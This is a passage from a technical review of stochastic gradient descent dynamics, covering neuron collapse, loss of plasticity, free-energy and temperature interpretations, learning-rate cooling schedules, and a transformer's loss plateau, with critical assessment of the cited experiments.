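Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, come close to such a test. Their method, *syre*, adds a small, fixed random offset to every weight and uses ordinary weight decay, which is equivalent to decaying each weight toward a random value near zero instead of toward zero. They prove that the method removes almost all mirror symmetries from the loss. In their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, small offsets made no significant difference to test accuracy.

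If collapse were an important cause of that network's good test accuracy, removing the symmetries should have lowered it. But the paper doesn't report how many neurons merged in these runs, and a small offset might leave many neurons nearly identical. The result therefore makes a large benefit from collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### When collapse harms learning

Collapse is more harmful when later tasks require the lost capacity. Ziyin uses collapse to explain loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on earlier tasks learns new ones less well. Once neurons become identical on the first task, SGD can't separate them for the second, so the network's capacity can only fall.

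Ziyin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on ten versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. The network's internal signals varied in fewer and fewer independent directions, and its test accuracy dropped. With *syre*, the number of directions and the accuracy both stayed roughly constant. The method also helped a simulated ant keep its performance when the ground's friction changed every five million steps.

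In another experiment, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 images without labels, then trained a simple classifier on its final-layer signals. Without *syre*, 70% of the directions in which these signals could vary were almost unused. *Syre* reduced this share to zero and raised the classifier's accuracy from 22.2% to between 31% and 33%. A classifier trained on signals from an earlier layer reached about 46% with or without *syre*, so this collapse explained only part of the final layer's lower accuracy.

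Neurons can get stuck even when they aren't exactly identical. In *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a network with two rectifier neurons and two inputs. The first task makes both neurons point in the same direction, and the second requires them to point in different directions. During the first task, weight decay shrinks the angle between them exponentially, but never to zero.

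If the angle between two neurons' weight vectors is δ, only a fraction δ/π of inputs activates one neuron and not the other. On all other inputs, SGD changes both neurons in the same way, and weight decay draws them closer together. The gradient averaged over all possible inputs separates the neurons, because the rare inputs have a large effect. But SGD separates them only when it samples one of these inputs, which become rarer as the neurons move closer together.

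Over the rest of training, SGD draws on average about bδ/(πλη) such inputs, where b is the batch size and λ the strength of weight decay. In one of the paper's examples, b is 16, the learning rate is 0.001, λ is 0.05 and the first task lasts for 400 units of time, or 400,000 steps. An initial angle of 1 radian would shrink to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in that time, so the expected number of such inputs is about 0.0002. Gradient descent with the exact average gradient separated the neurons after about 34 units of time, but none of the four SGD runs from the same weights separated them.

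This trap resembles stochastic collapse, but it would exist even if noise did not attract the neurons to each other. It depends on weight decay and on how rarely the useful examples appear. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a small learning rate η and a long enough first task, SGD very probably stays stuck for a time that grows exponentially with 1/η. A smaller learning rate therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the first task is short.

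Removing the symmetry and adding random noise to the gradient are general remedies for collapse that Ziyin suggests. Either one prevented the loss of plasticity in a continual linear regression. Added noise works because it doesn't vanish when the weights reach the mirror, so it can push them off again.

Another way to remove symmetries is to design the network without them. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) introduces two ways to modify standard networks to have fewer symmetries. Bayesian training of the modified networks was faster and more effective.

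## Convolutional networks trained at a constant learning rate

Ziyin and colleagues solved for SGD's stationary distribution for two weights, but nobody can do this for a full convolutional network. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead measured loss and entropy to test whether SGD trades one against the other as if it minimised a free energy. Earlier researchers had tried to derive a temperature from the training settings.

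### Learning rate over batch size as a temperature

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) models SGD near a minimum at a constant learning rate. The model assumes small steps, a quadratic loss, and Gaussian minibatch noise with the same covariance everywhere. SGD then moves like a particle on a spring under random kicks, and its stationary distribution is Gaussian. In a direction with curvature c, the variance of the weights is (η/b) × s²/(2c), where η is the learning rate, b the batch size and s² the variance of the gradient on a single example. The learning rate and batch size therefore affect the variance only through their ratio. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei wanted to choose the settings so that this Gaussian approximates a Bayesian posterior, an aim they had already set out in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*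 (2016).

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis beyond the neighbourhood of a minimum. They defined a noise scale of about ηP/b for P training examples, where the factor P appears because their energy is the total loss. They argued that the gradient pulls the weights toward deep minima while noise drives them toward broad ones. They therefore expected an intermediate batch size to give the best test accuracy at a fixed learning rate.

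They found such a peak in a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and to the size of the training set above about 20,000 images. Above a learning rate of about 3, even the accuracy at the best batch size fell rapidly, which they attribute to the finite size of the steps.

These results are good evidence that the ratio of learning rate to batch size affects test accuracy. They don't show that the weights follow a Gibbs distribution, because any effect that depends on the ratio would produce the same scaling. Smith and Le note that the noise scale acts as a true temperature only if the noise is constant and equal in all directions.

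Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, worked out what happens when the noise in SGD varies between directions or from point to point. They write the stationary distribution as exp(−Φ/T), with T = η/(2b), where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. SGD then minimises a free energy in which the potential Φ replaces the loss. One can write any distribution in this form, so the important result is that Φ does not depend on T, which they prove under an assumption about how the weights circulate. Φ equals the loss only if the noise is the same in all directions and at every point. In the small networks they measured, the noise was appreciable in only 0.3% to 2% of directions.

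For example, suppose a valley has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the noise variance is proportional to the curvature. The weights then vary equally in both directions, so Φ is a round bowl even though the loss is a steep-sided trough. If the noise is strongest at an angle to these two directions, the weights also circulate around the minimum, even though their overall distribution stays the same.

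Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such loops in a small fully connected network trained for 100,000 passes through reduced-size images of digits. The weights' movements had slow periodic components, and the weights' values stayed correlated over long times. A slow drift toward lower loss could explain some of this, since the gradient was still shrinking during the run.

Mathematicians have not proved that SGD always reaches a stationary distribution. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, note that with P training examples, minibatch noise at any point acts in at most P − 1 directions, so a network with more weights than examples has no noise in some directions. They prove that at least one stationary distribution exists if, among other conditions, the loss rises fast enough far from the origin. They could prove convergence to a unique one only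 after adding Gaussian noise in every direction.

### Loss and entropy at 28 learning rates

Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1. The version with 64 channels could classify every training image correctly, but the version with 8 channels was too small to do so. Each run lasted 1.6 million steps with batches of 128, or about 4,100 passes through the data. The team drew every batch independently, which avoids the cancellation of errors that Kühn and Rosenow found when SGD uses each example once per pass.

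They also had to keep the effective learning rate constant. In these networks, normalisation layers make the output independent of the overall size of the weights, but that size still affects how far each step turns the weight vector. If the vector doubles in length, the same learning rate has a quarter of the effect. The researchers therefore kept the last layer fixed and rescaled the remaining weights after every step to keep them on a sphere of radius 1.

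They estimated entropy from 1,000 successive weight settings, as follows:

1. Connect each setting to its 50 nearest neighbours among the 1,000.
2. Add up the lengths of all the connections to get a total ℓ.
3. For a network with D weights, take S = D ln ℓ − (D − 1) ln 1,000.

Doubling all the distances raises this estimate by D ln 2. The estimate omits an unknown constant, which is the same for every distribution and so cancels in comparisons between learning rates.

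Let U be the average loss, S the entropy and T the temperature. If U − TS is lowest at the learning rate used, a slight change in that rate barely changes U − TS, so T must equal dU/dS. For example, if a slightly higher learning rate raised the loss by 0.01 and the entropy by 1,000, the temperature would be 0.00001.

In the small network, loss and entropy levelled off at all but the lowest learning rates. Both levels rose with the learning rate until they approached the values for random points on the sphere. The researchers excluded runs that had not settled or were close to random behaviour, which left 18 learning rates between 0.00018 and 0.01. Over this range, the temperature rose steadily, roughly as a power of the learning rate.

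The large network behaved similarly at 11 learning rates between 0.001 and 0.0052. Its temperature rose as about the same power of the learning rate but was much lower, because its entropy was much higher. Experiments with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. In all these networks, a higher learning rate made SGD settle at a higher loss, with the weights spread over a larger region.

### Networks that can fit every image

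At low learning rates, where the large network never settled, dU/dS fell toward zero as training continued. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute this to vanishing noise, which they illustrate with a model in which the weights are a point on an ordinary sphere and each training example has zero loss along one great circle. Two great circles always cross, so with two examples SGD converges to a crossing and stops. A third circle generally misses those crossings, so with three examples at least one has a nonzero gradient at every point on the sphere, and SGD never stops.

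The evidence from the real network is less clear. If the gradient on every example vanishes at the minimum, the single-example gradients should shrink in proportion to the full gradient. They shrank more slowly, as the full gradient to the power 0.78. When the full gradient fell by a factor of 100, the single-example gradients fell by a factor of about 36. With smaller training sets, the power approached 1. On all 50,000 images, the runs were too short to show whether the noise would vanish or settle at a low level.

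The falling ratio also does not show that noise is responsible. Suppose all distances near a zero-loss minimum shrink in proportion to r. The loss then falls as r² and the estimated entropy changes as D ln r, so dU/dS is 2U/D, which goes to zero with the loss. Full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise, would give the same result. At low learning rates, this "temperature" may therefore measure only how close the network is to the minimum.

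### How strong is the test?

The researchers chose T so that the free energy would be lowest at the observed learning rate, so that minimum is not itself evidence. The evidence is that such a T exists over a wide range of learning rates and increases with the learning rate. This happens when both loss and entropy increase with the learning rate and each further unit of entropy comes with a larger increase in loss than the one before. The networks could have failed this test, but distributions other than a Gibbs distribution can also pass it.

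The valley with curvatures 100 and 1 passes the test even though its weights don't follow a Gibbs distribution. With noise variance proportional to curvature and a weight variance of 0.001 in both directions, the average loss is 0.0505. The steep direction contributes 99% of that loss, whereas in a Gibbs distribution each direction would contribute half. Multiplying the learning rate by some factor multiplies the average loss by the same factor and adds the factor's logarithm to the entropy, so dU/dS is 0.0505 and rises in proportion to the learning rate. Yet a Gibbs distribution with the same average loss would have 1.6 more entropy, and so a lower free energy. Sadrtdinov and colleagues couldn't have detected this difference, because they compared each distribution only with those at other learning rates.

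Their entropy is also local, because a thousand successive settings of the weights describe the region that one run explores in a short stretch of training, not the number of solutions elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that noise kept a run in a larger region at a higher loss, but not that noise favours many poor solutions over separate, rarer good ones. The size of the temperature is also uncertain, because 1,000 points span at most 999 dimensions, while the formula assumes that the weights spread in all D dimensions.

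Sadrtdinov and colleagues' follow-up on the ideal-gas analogy calculates the temperature from the training settings and the measured noise. Here the balance between noise and weight decay sets the length of the weight vector, which gives

T = √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))),

where λ is the strength of weight decay, σ² the noise variance per direction on a sphere of radius 1 and d the number of weights. If σ² stays the same, cutting the learning rate to a quarter eventually only halves the temperature, because the weight vector shrinks and each step turns it further.

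In a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, however, σ² depended on the settings. With a weight decay of 0.1, the calculated temperature fell as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.32. Because the noise was stronger in some directions than in others, the relevant energy was a potential like Chaudhari and Soatto's Φ rather than the loss. This potential has no known formula for such networks, so the researchers could not test whether SGD had minimised the free energy.

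### Lowering the learning rate as cooling

If noise keeps the loss high, lowering the learning rate should reduce it, much as cooling lets a physical system settle into states of lower energy. Increasing the batch size should have a similar effect if only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. Smith and Le report that *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) confirmed this in experiments.

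In a quadratic valley with constant noise of variance σ² per step, each curved direction adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss, where η is the learning rate. Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts this excess by a factor of ten, but the weights take ten times as many steps to adjust. At the lower rate, the excess loss approaches its new level with a time constant of 50 steps in a direction of curvature 1, and 5,000 steps in one of curvature 0.01. If the learning rate falls too quickly, the weights almost stop moving while the flatter directions still have much of their excess loss.

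Cooling, or lowering the learning rate during training, helps only if there is noise left to remove. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) analyses SGD with noise that shrinks in proportion to the gradient. In one direction with curvature 1 and noise half as large as the gradient, a constant learning rate of 0.8 multiplies the average squared distance from the minimum by 0.2 at every step, and any lower rate is slower. If part of the noise is constant, the loss at a constant learning rate levels off above its minimum, and cooling helps again. Noise that shrinks with the gradient corresponds to a network that can fit every example, and partly constant noise corresponds to one that can't.

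Some optimisers use only the sign of each gradient component, so every step has the same length however close the weights are to the minimum. They keep overshooting even without noise, which leaves an excess loss proportional to η².

Singh and colleagues checked this on a small network trained to recognise digits from 1,500 images. Its minibatch noise shrank with the gradient, though less than proportionally. When they lowered the learning rate over 95% of the run, SGD ended with 2.4 times the training loss it reached at a constant rate. Lowering the rate reduced the sign-based method's loss from 0.077 to 0.066. Adam resembles a sign-based method in theory, but it behaved like SGD here because its steps also shrank as the network fitted the data.

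### Cooling language models

Developers of language models often use a schedule with a short warm-up, a long plateau at a constant learning rate and a final decay. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain this schedule in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* with a loss surface shaped like a river valley. The loss falls slowly along the river, while noise bounces the weights between the valley's steep walls. The plateau moves the weights quickly downstream, and the decay then lets them settle onto the riverbed.

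The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, for 10,000 steps and varied the learning rate at the end of the decay. Above a certain value, the final loss on held-out text was close to 3.145 + 110 × the final learning rate, a linear relationship that would be expected if the excess loss is proportional to temperature. Ending at 0.0002 instead of 0.0006 lowers the loss by 0.044. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose at lower rates, which the researchers attribute to cooling too fast, since the decay lasted only 1,000 steps.

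They estimate from the slope of the line that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the total, are steep valley directions. The estimate is rough because they treat Adam as a sign-based method and assume equally strong noise in every direction.

For a single curvature c, they also derive the fastest way to cool. The learning rate should drop to half its plateau value at once and then follow

η(t) = (η/2)/(1 + cηt/2),

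where η is the plateau rate and t counts the steps since the decay began. Reaching zero would take forever. In a simulation with 10,000 equally curved directions, this schedule gave the lowest loss of those they tried. When the curvatures differed, no single schedule suited them all, because flatter directions need slower cooling.

Other models lead to different advice:

- *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) compares schedules that hold the learning rate constant and then lower it in a straight line. The best one has no plateau and decays throughout the run.
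- Liu and Hu (2025), in *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, argue for a high plateau. The Mpemba effect is the faster cooling of a hotter system. In their simple model, for some loss surfaces, a particular plateau rate eliminates the slowest part of the later cooling.
- Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, derives a minimum irreversible cost for moving from one distribution of networks to another in a limited time. Okanohara expects excess cost to cause instability or poor reproducibility, not necessarily worse final performance. The work is purely theoretical.

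None of these explains common practice. Singh and colleagues note that decaying the learning rate over roughly the last 20% to 35% of the run works well in real language-model training. In their models, which combine a fixed loss surface with noise, the best choice is either no decay or decay over most or all of the run. They suggest that the difference comes from something these models leave out, such as changes in what the network learns during training.

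Some evidence suggests that the effect of cooling is largely separate from what happens on the plateau. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that generate text by gradually removing noise from a sequence. A final decay lowered their loss by about 2.45% without changing the best learning rate or batch size.

Energy and entropy also compete directly in the river-valley model. If the valley narrows downstream, noise pushes the weights upstream toward the wider part, as in Di Carlo and colleagues' calculation. Suppose that for each unit of distance along the river, the riverbed drops by 0.01 and the curvature of one valley direction doubles. The noise then adds an upward slope of (T/2) ln 2, which cancels the descent at a temperature of T = 0.029. With 1,000 such directions, the slopes cancel at about T = 0.00003. Above that temperature, the weights drift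 to a wider region with a higher loss. Liu and colleagues call this *entropic trapping*.

They looked for this force in GPT-2. Without it, and with small enough steps, progress along the river should depend only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A thousand steps at 0.0012 should then make as much progress as two thousand at 0.0006. They compared runs with learning-rate plateaus of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, and brought every run to the same final rate of 0.0006 so that the excess loss from noise would be equal. For the same sum, the losses were nearly equal, though slightly lower in the runs with lower plateaus.

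That small advantage is consistent with a valley that narrows slightly, although errors from larger steps could also produce it. Either way, entropy hindered the model little. The runs covered only early training, and Liu and colleagues suggest the effect could grow if the valleys sharpen later.

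## A transformer that stays on a partial answer

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained a small transformer that reached a poor solution within a few hundred steps, stayed there for thousands more and then suddenly reached the good one. It stayed at the poor solution longer when the learning rate was higher. Sahasrabudhe argues that gradient noise holds the network there through an entropic force. This idea comes from the theory of the entropic loss, which replaces the count of solutions with a penalty on gradients.

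### Finite steps as a penalty on gradients

With an infinitely small learning rate, gradient descent would follow a smooth downhill path called gradient flow. A real step goes straight along the gradient at its starting point and misses how the gradient changes on the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out which loss a smooth path would have to descend to end up where the real steps do:

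1. Let g be the gradient and H the matrix of curvatures at the weights w. Gradient flow that runs for a time η, the learning rate, ends at w − ηg + ½η²Hg, ignoring terms of order η³.
2. A gradient descent step ends at w − ηg, so the two differ by ½η²Hg.
3. Adding (η/4)|g|² to the loss adds ½ηHg to its gradient. Over a time η, this shifts the flow by −½η²Hg, which cancels the difference.

To this order, gradient descent follows gradient flow on the modified loss L + (η/4)|g|². For example, with the loss ½w² and a learning rate of 0.2, one gradient descent step multiplies w by 0.8. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies w by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified loss.

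In SGD, the same calculation applies to each minibatch. Averaging over minibatches gives the entropic loss

F(w) = L(w) + (η/4) E|g_B|²,

where g_B is the gradient on one minibatch and E is the average over minibatches. With independently drawn examples, this average equals the squared full gradient plus the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the batch size. At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so the penalty is proportional to the minibatch noise level.

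The averaging needs a separate justification because one SGD step equals a full-batch step on average, so the noise part of the penalty can only build up over several steps. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) proves a result for SGD that shuffles the examples and uses each one once per pass: if the learning rate is small, the average path stays close to smooth descent on a loss with this kind of penalty.

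The entropic loss also reproduces two results for the network that multiplies its input by two weights, u and w. It makes u² − w² decay at the rate given by the law of balance. It also turns the useless solution u = w = 0 into a minimum once the learning rate exceeds the critical level, corrected for finite steps. That level is 0.25 when the true slope is 1, the label noise has variance 1 and each batch contains one example.

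So the penalty can stabilise a poor solution. Two solutions have the same entropic loss when the learning rate η equals four times their difference in training loss divided by their difference in average squared minibatch gradient. This learning rate is like a crossing temperature. But if the good solution fits every example exactly, all its minibatch gradients are zero, so no learning rate gives a poor solution the lower entropic loss.

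### An entropy that counts nothing

*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) calls the penalty an effective entropy because it measures how far training is from being reversible, although it doesn't count weight settings or measure their volume. In thermodynamics, an increase in entropy likewise marks an irreversible process. Suppose a network takes one step down the gradient and then one step back up, using the gradient at the new point. With the loss ½w² and a learning rate η of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 0.9 and back to only 0.99. In general, the gap between the starting and final weights is 2η times the gradient of the penalty, to leading order.

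The sign is different, though. Higher entropy lowers the free energy, but the entropic loss adds its "entropy" to the training loss, so SGD should reduce this "entropy".

Ziyin and colleagues predict that all the layers in a network of rectifiers trained without weight decay will end up with the same average squared gradient, because the penalty differs between rescaled copies of a solution. Weight decay instead favours layers with equal squared weights, so training with it should settle on a compromise between the two. In a two-layer network trained on images of digits, the layers' gradients became more equal as the penalty fell.

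They also predict that if two deep linear networks are trained separately on the same task, the signals in any two hidden layers should differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, even if one network receives transformed inputs. Two six-layer networks trained on transformed images of digits behaved this way.

Ziyin and colleagues' example from ordinary training is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate dropped after 100 passes through the data, the gradients grew, as they would if the penalty on them weakened. They argue that only the entropic loss can explain this. This claim is too strong, because a lower learning rate can also change the overall size of the weights in such networks, which changes the size of the gradients.

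### Choosing among equally good solutions

Two studies from 2026 test the entropic loss in cases where different solutions have the same training loss. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) analysed deep linear networks with several outputs and noisy labels. These networks have infinitely many solutions with the lowest possible training loss, some of them arbitrarily sharp. The ones with the lowest entropic loss all have the same sharpness, so the sharpness that training reaches should not depend on the starting weights.

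SGD should converge to the flattest solution if the label noise is independent and equally strong in every output, and to a sharper one if the noise is uneven. For a two-layer network that copies two inputs to two outputs, the formula gives a total curvature 2.3 times the minimum when the noise is ten times as large in one output as in the other, and 18 times the minimum when it is a hundred times as large.

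This happens because the total curvature counts every output equally, while the penalty weights each output by the variance of its label noise. SGD can lower the penalty by making the noisy output less sensitive to changes in the weights, even if the quiet output becomes more sensitive. In the example with a ratio of ten, the product of the nonzero curvatures is also about seven times as high as in the flattest solution. The valley where SGD settles therefore has less volume, and less entropy in the sense of the free energy.

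In experiments with linear networks, uneven noise made the solution sharper during SGD, and the sharpening stopped after the switch to full-batch descent. Uneven noise also led to sharper solutions in rectifier networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer linear network to copy its input. Each layer adds its input to a weighted version of that input, so the network copies perfectly if all its weights are zero. It also copies perfectly if the second layer undoes whatever the first layer does, and all these solutions have the same loss. The labels were the inputs plus random noise, so the minibatch gradients never vanished.

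If the first layer multiplies one direction of the input by a, the second must divide it by a. The penalty is then proportional to a² + λ/a², where λ is the noise variance in that direction relative to the average. This is lowest when a⁴ = λ. So if one direction has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer should stretch it twice as much.

With 16 inputs, SGD closely followed this fourth-root law. Weight decay moved the factors toward 1 by about the predicted amounts, but not all the way. When the researchers wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, the weights instead collapsed to zero, as predicted.

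The learned layers differed from the theory's predictions when the directions in which the inputs varied did not line up with those of the label noise. Arditi and colleagues say they do not yet understand when minimising the entropic loss correctly predicts where SGD ends up.

The transformer is a harder case than either of these, because its partial answer has a much higher loss than the full one.

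### One answer out of K

Sahasrabudhe gave the transformer random strings of six characters. Each string had K possible answers of four characters, and a two-character selector determined which one was correct. If the network ignores the selector, it can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/K, which results in a loss of ln K (3.00 when K = 20). It can reach a loss of zero by using the selector.

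The transformer had four layers and about 600,000 weights. In the standard runs, Sahasrabudhe trained it with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128. For every K between 3 and 36, the loss fell to about ln K within a few hundred steps, stayed there, and then dropped sharply to near zero. The waiting time is the number of steps until the loss falls below half of ln K.

The network was already changing during the wait. Swapping the selectors between examples did not affect the loss at first, but began to about halfway through. In the middle of the drop, with K = 20, disabling a single attention head (one of the units that pass information between positions in the sequence) raised the loss by 1.72.

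Nearly all the strings then improved together. At K = 20, the network had reached 80% accuracy on none of the 200 tested strings after half the waiting time, and on 87% of them after one and a half times the waiting time.

The wait depended on the number of examples but not on K. With 10,000 examples, it was about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 3,000 examples it was 450 steps, and with 36,000 it was 8,750. The last two waits equal 19 and 31 passes through the data, so a twelvefold increase in examples raised the number of passes by only about 60%.

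### More noise, a longer wait

Sahasrabudhe tested the effect of noise at K = 20. With a batch size of 128, the wait rose from 2,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 to 7,550 steps at 0.002. Measured in training examples, which the paper calls tokens, the wait rose from 269,000 to 966,000, so a roughly sevenfold higher learning rate made it 3.6 times as long. Training failed at a learning rate of 0.005.

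A second test varied the batch size at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Batch size | Steps before the drop | Examples before the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

Small batches need more steps partly because each step uses fewer examples, so the last column is the fairer comparison. The smallest batches needed 1.8 times as many examples as batches of 128. But batches of 512 needed more examples than batches of 128 or 256, so the trend is not monotonic. The 512 run is also hard to compare with the others because its learning rate was warming up for half of its 1,000 steps.

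In a third test, some labels were wrong answers for the same string. With 20% of labels wrong, the network needed 6.55 million examples. As Sahasrabudhe acknowledges, wrong labels also make the task harder, so this test can't isolate the effect of noise.

If the network had needed noise to carry it over a barrier, more noise should have shortened its time on the partial answer. Curvature measurements also suggest a saddle rather than a minimum. At K = 20, the curvature was 2.8 in the steepest direction but −0.005 in another, where the loss fell very gradually.

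The size of the noise effect is uncertain because most results come from a single random seed. Three runs at K = 20, with apparently the same standard settings, stayed on the partial answer for 3,200, 3,950 and about 8,700 steps. This spread is larger than the effect of batch size. At a learning rate of 0.002, the average over three seeds was 5,750 steps, not 7,550.

There is better evidence that very high learning rates cause delay, since the wait at 0.003 averaged 30,300 steps over three seeds. For smaller K, the wait did not rise steadily with the learning rate. At K = 10, it fell from 9,867 steps at 0.005 to 8,533 at 0.007.

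The two noise tests agree better when noise is measured in a way that suits AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, the size of the random steps depends only on the learning rate, while the useful part of each step grows as the square root of the batch size. The learning rate divided by that square root is then a better measure of noise than the usual minibatch noise level. By this measure, the run with a learning rate of 0.002 and batches of 128 was as noisy as the one with 0.001 and batches of 32. They needed 966,000 and 742,000 examples, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Noise therefore probably contributes to the delay.

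### Does an entropic force hold the network back?

Sahasrabudhe argues that the gradient is small on the plateau because the gradients from the K answers to each string cancel, and that noise penalises any move away from this state. But they cancel only over the whole data set. With 1,000 strings and 20 answers each, an example in a batch of 128 shares that batch with only 0.12 other examples of the same string, on average. The minibatch gradients, which the entropic loss penalises, are therefore not zero on the plateau, whereas they are all zero at the good solution. The training loss is also lower there, so the entropic loss favours the good solution at every learning rate.

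The penalty could still slow the network's escape from this saddle if minibatch gradients grew along the way out. For plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the part of the penalty that comes from the full gradient would slow the escape by only 0.00025%, so any noticeable delay would have to come from the part due to minibatch noise.

This idea fits the measured curvature, which in the steepest direction rose from about 1–10 on the plateau to 30–80 during the drop. If the valley narrows on the way out, noise pushes the weights back toward the wider part, as in Di Carlo and colleagues' calculation. But large steps overshoot in a steep valley even without noise, so the rise in curvature could also explain why high learning rates fail.

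Sahasrabudhe also suggests that minibatch noise acts mostly along steep directions, so it rarely pushes the weights along the shallow direction that leads away from the partial answer. This could explain why noise helps little, but not why more noise keeps the model there longer. Sahasrabudhe leaves the decisive measurement, the strength of the noise along each direction of curvature, for future work.

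The penalty derived for SGD also can't simply be applied to these runs, because they use AdamW. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived the corresponding correction for Adam, which differs from AdamW only in how it handles weight decay. With full batches and the usual settings, this correction has the opposite sign to the SGD penalty, so it favours larger gradients. Minibatch noise can offset this, depending on the batch size and on how long past gradients affect Adam's updates.

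The choice of optimiser affects plateaus in general. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), replacing SGD with Adam greatly shortened the plateau of a one-layer transformer. The plateau also lengthened more slowly with Adam as the task became harder.

Ordinary difficulty in training could produce much the same data. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) analysed a student network that starts almost unrelated to its teacher. No force holds the student on a plateau, but the overlap between the two networks grows exponentially from a very small value, so the loss hardly changes for a long time and then falls quickly. With three neurons in each network and a typical starting overlap of 0.01, extrapolating their formula for small learning rates gives a loss that has fallen by only 1.3% halfway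 through the time it takes to halve.

In the same model, an intermediate learning rate needs the least data to halve the loss. Higher rates need more data, and training fails if the rate is too high. Sahasrabudhe's four learning rates may all have been above such an optimum, since the lowest was the fastest and a rate close enough to zero would have to be slower.

The plateau may also last until the network learns where to direct its attention. Gopalani and Hu (2025) found in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that slow learning of attention patterns was a key bottleneck in small transformers with similar plateaus. Changing the attention directly greatly changed how long the plateau lasted. This fits the early response to the selector in Sahasrabudhe's network.

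Training on the full batch at a high learning rate would help to separate these explanations, because the delay should become short again if minibatch noise causes it but stay long if the steps are too large. Sahasrabudhe proposes adding noise of equal strength in every direction, while leaving the labels unchanged, to test whether the direction of the noise matters.
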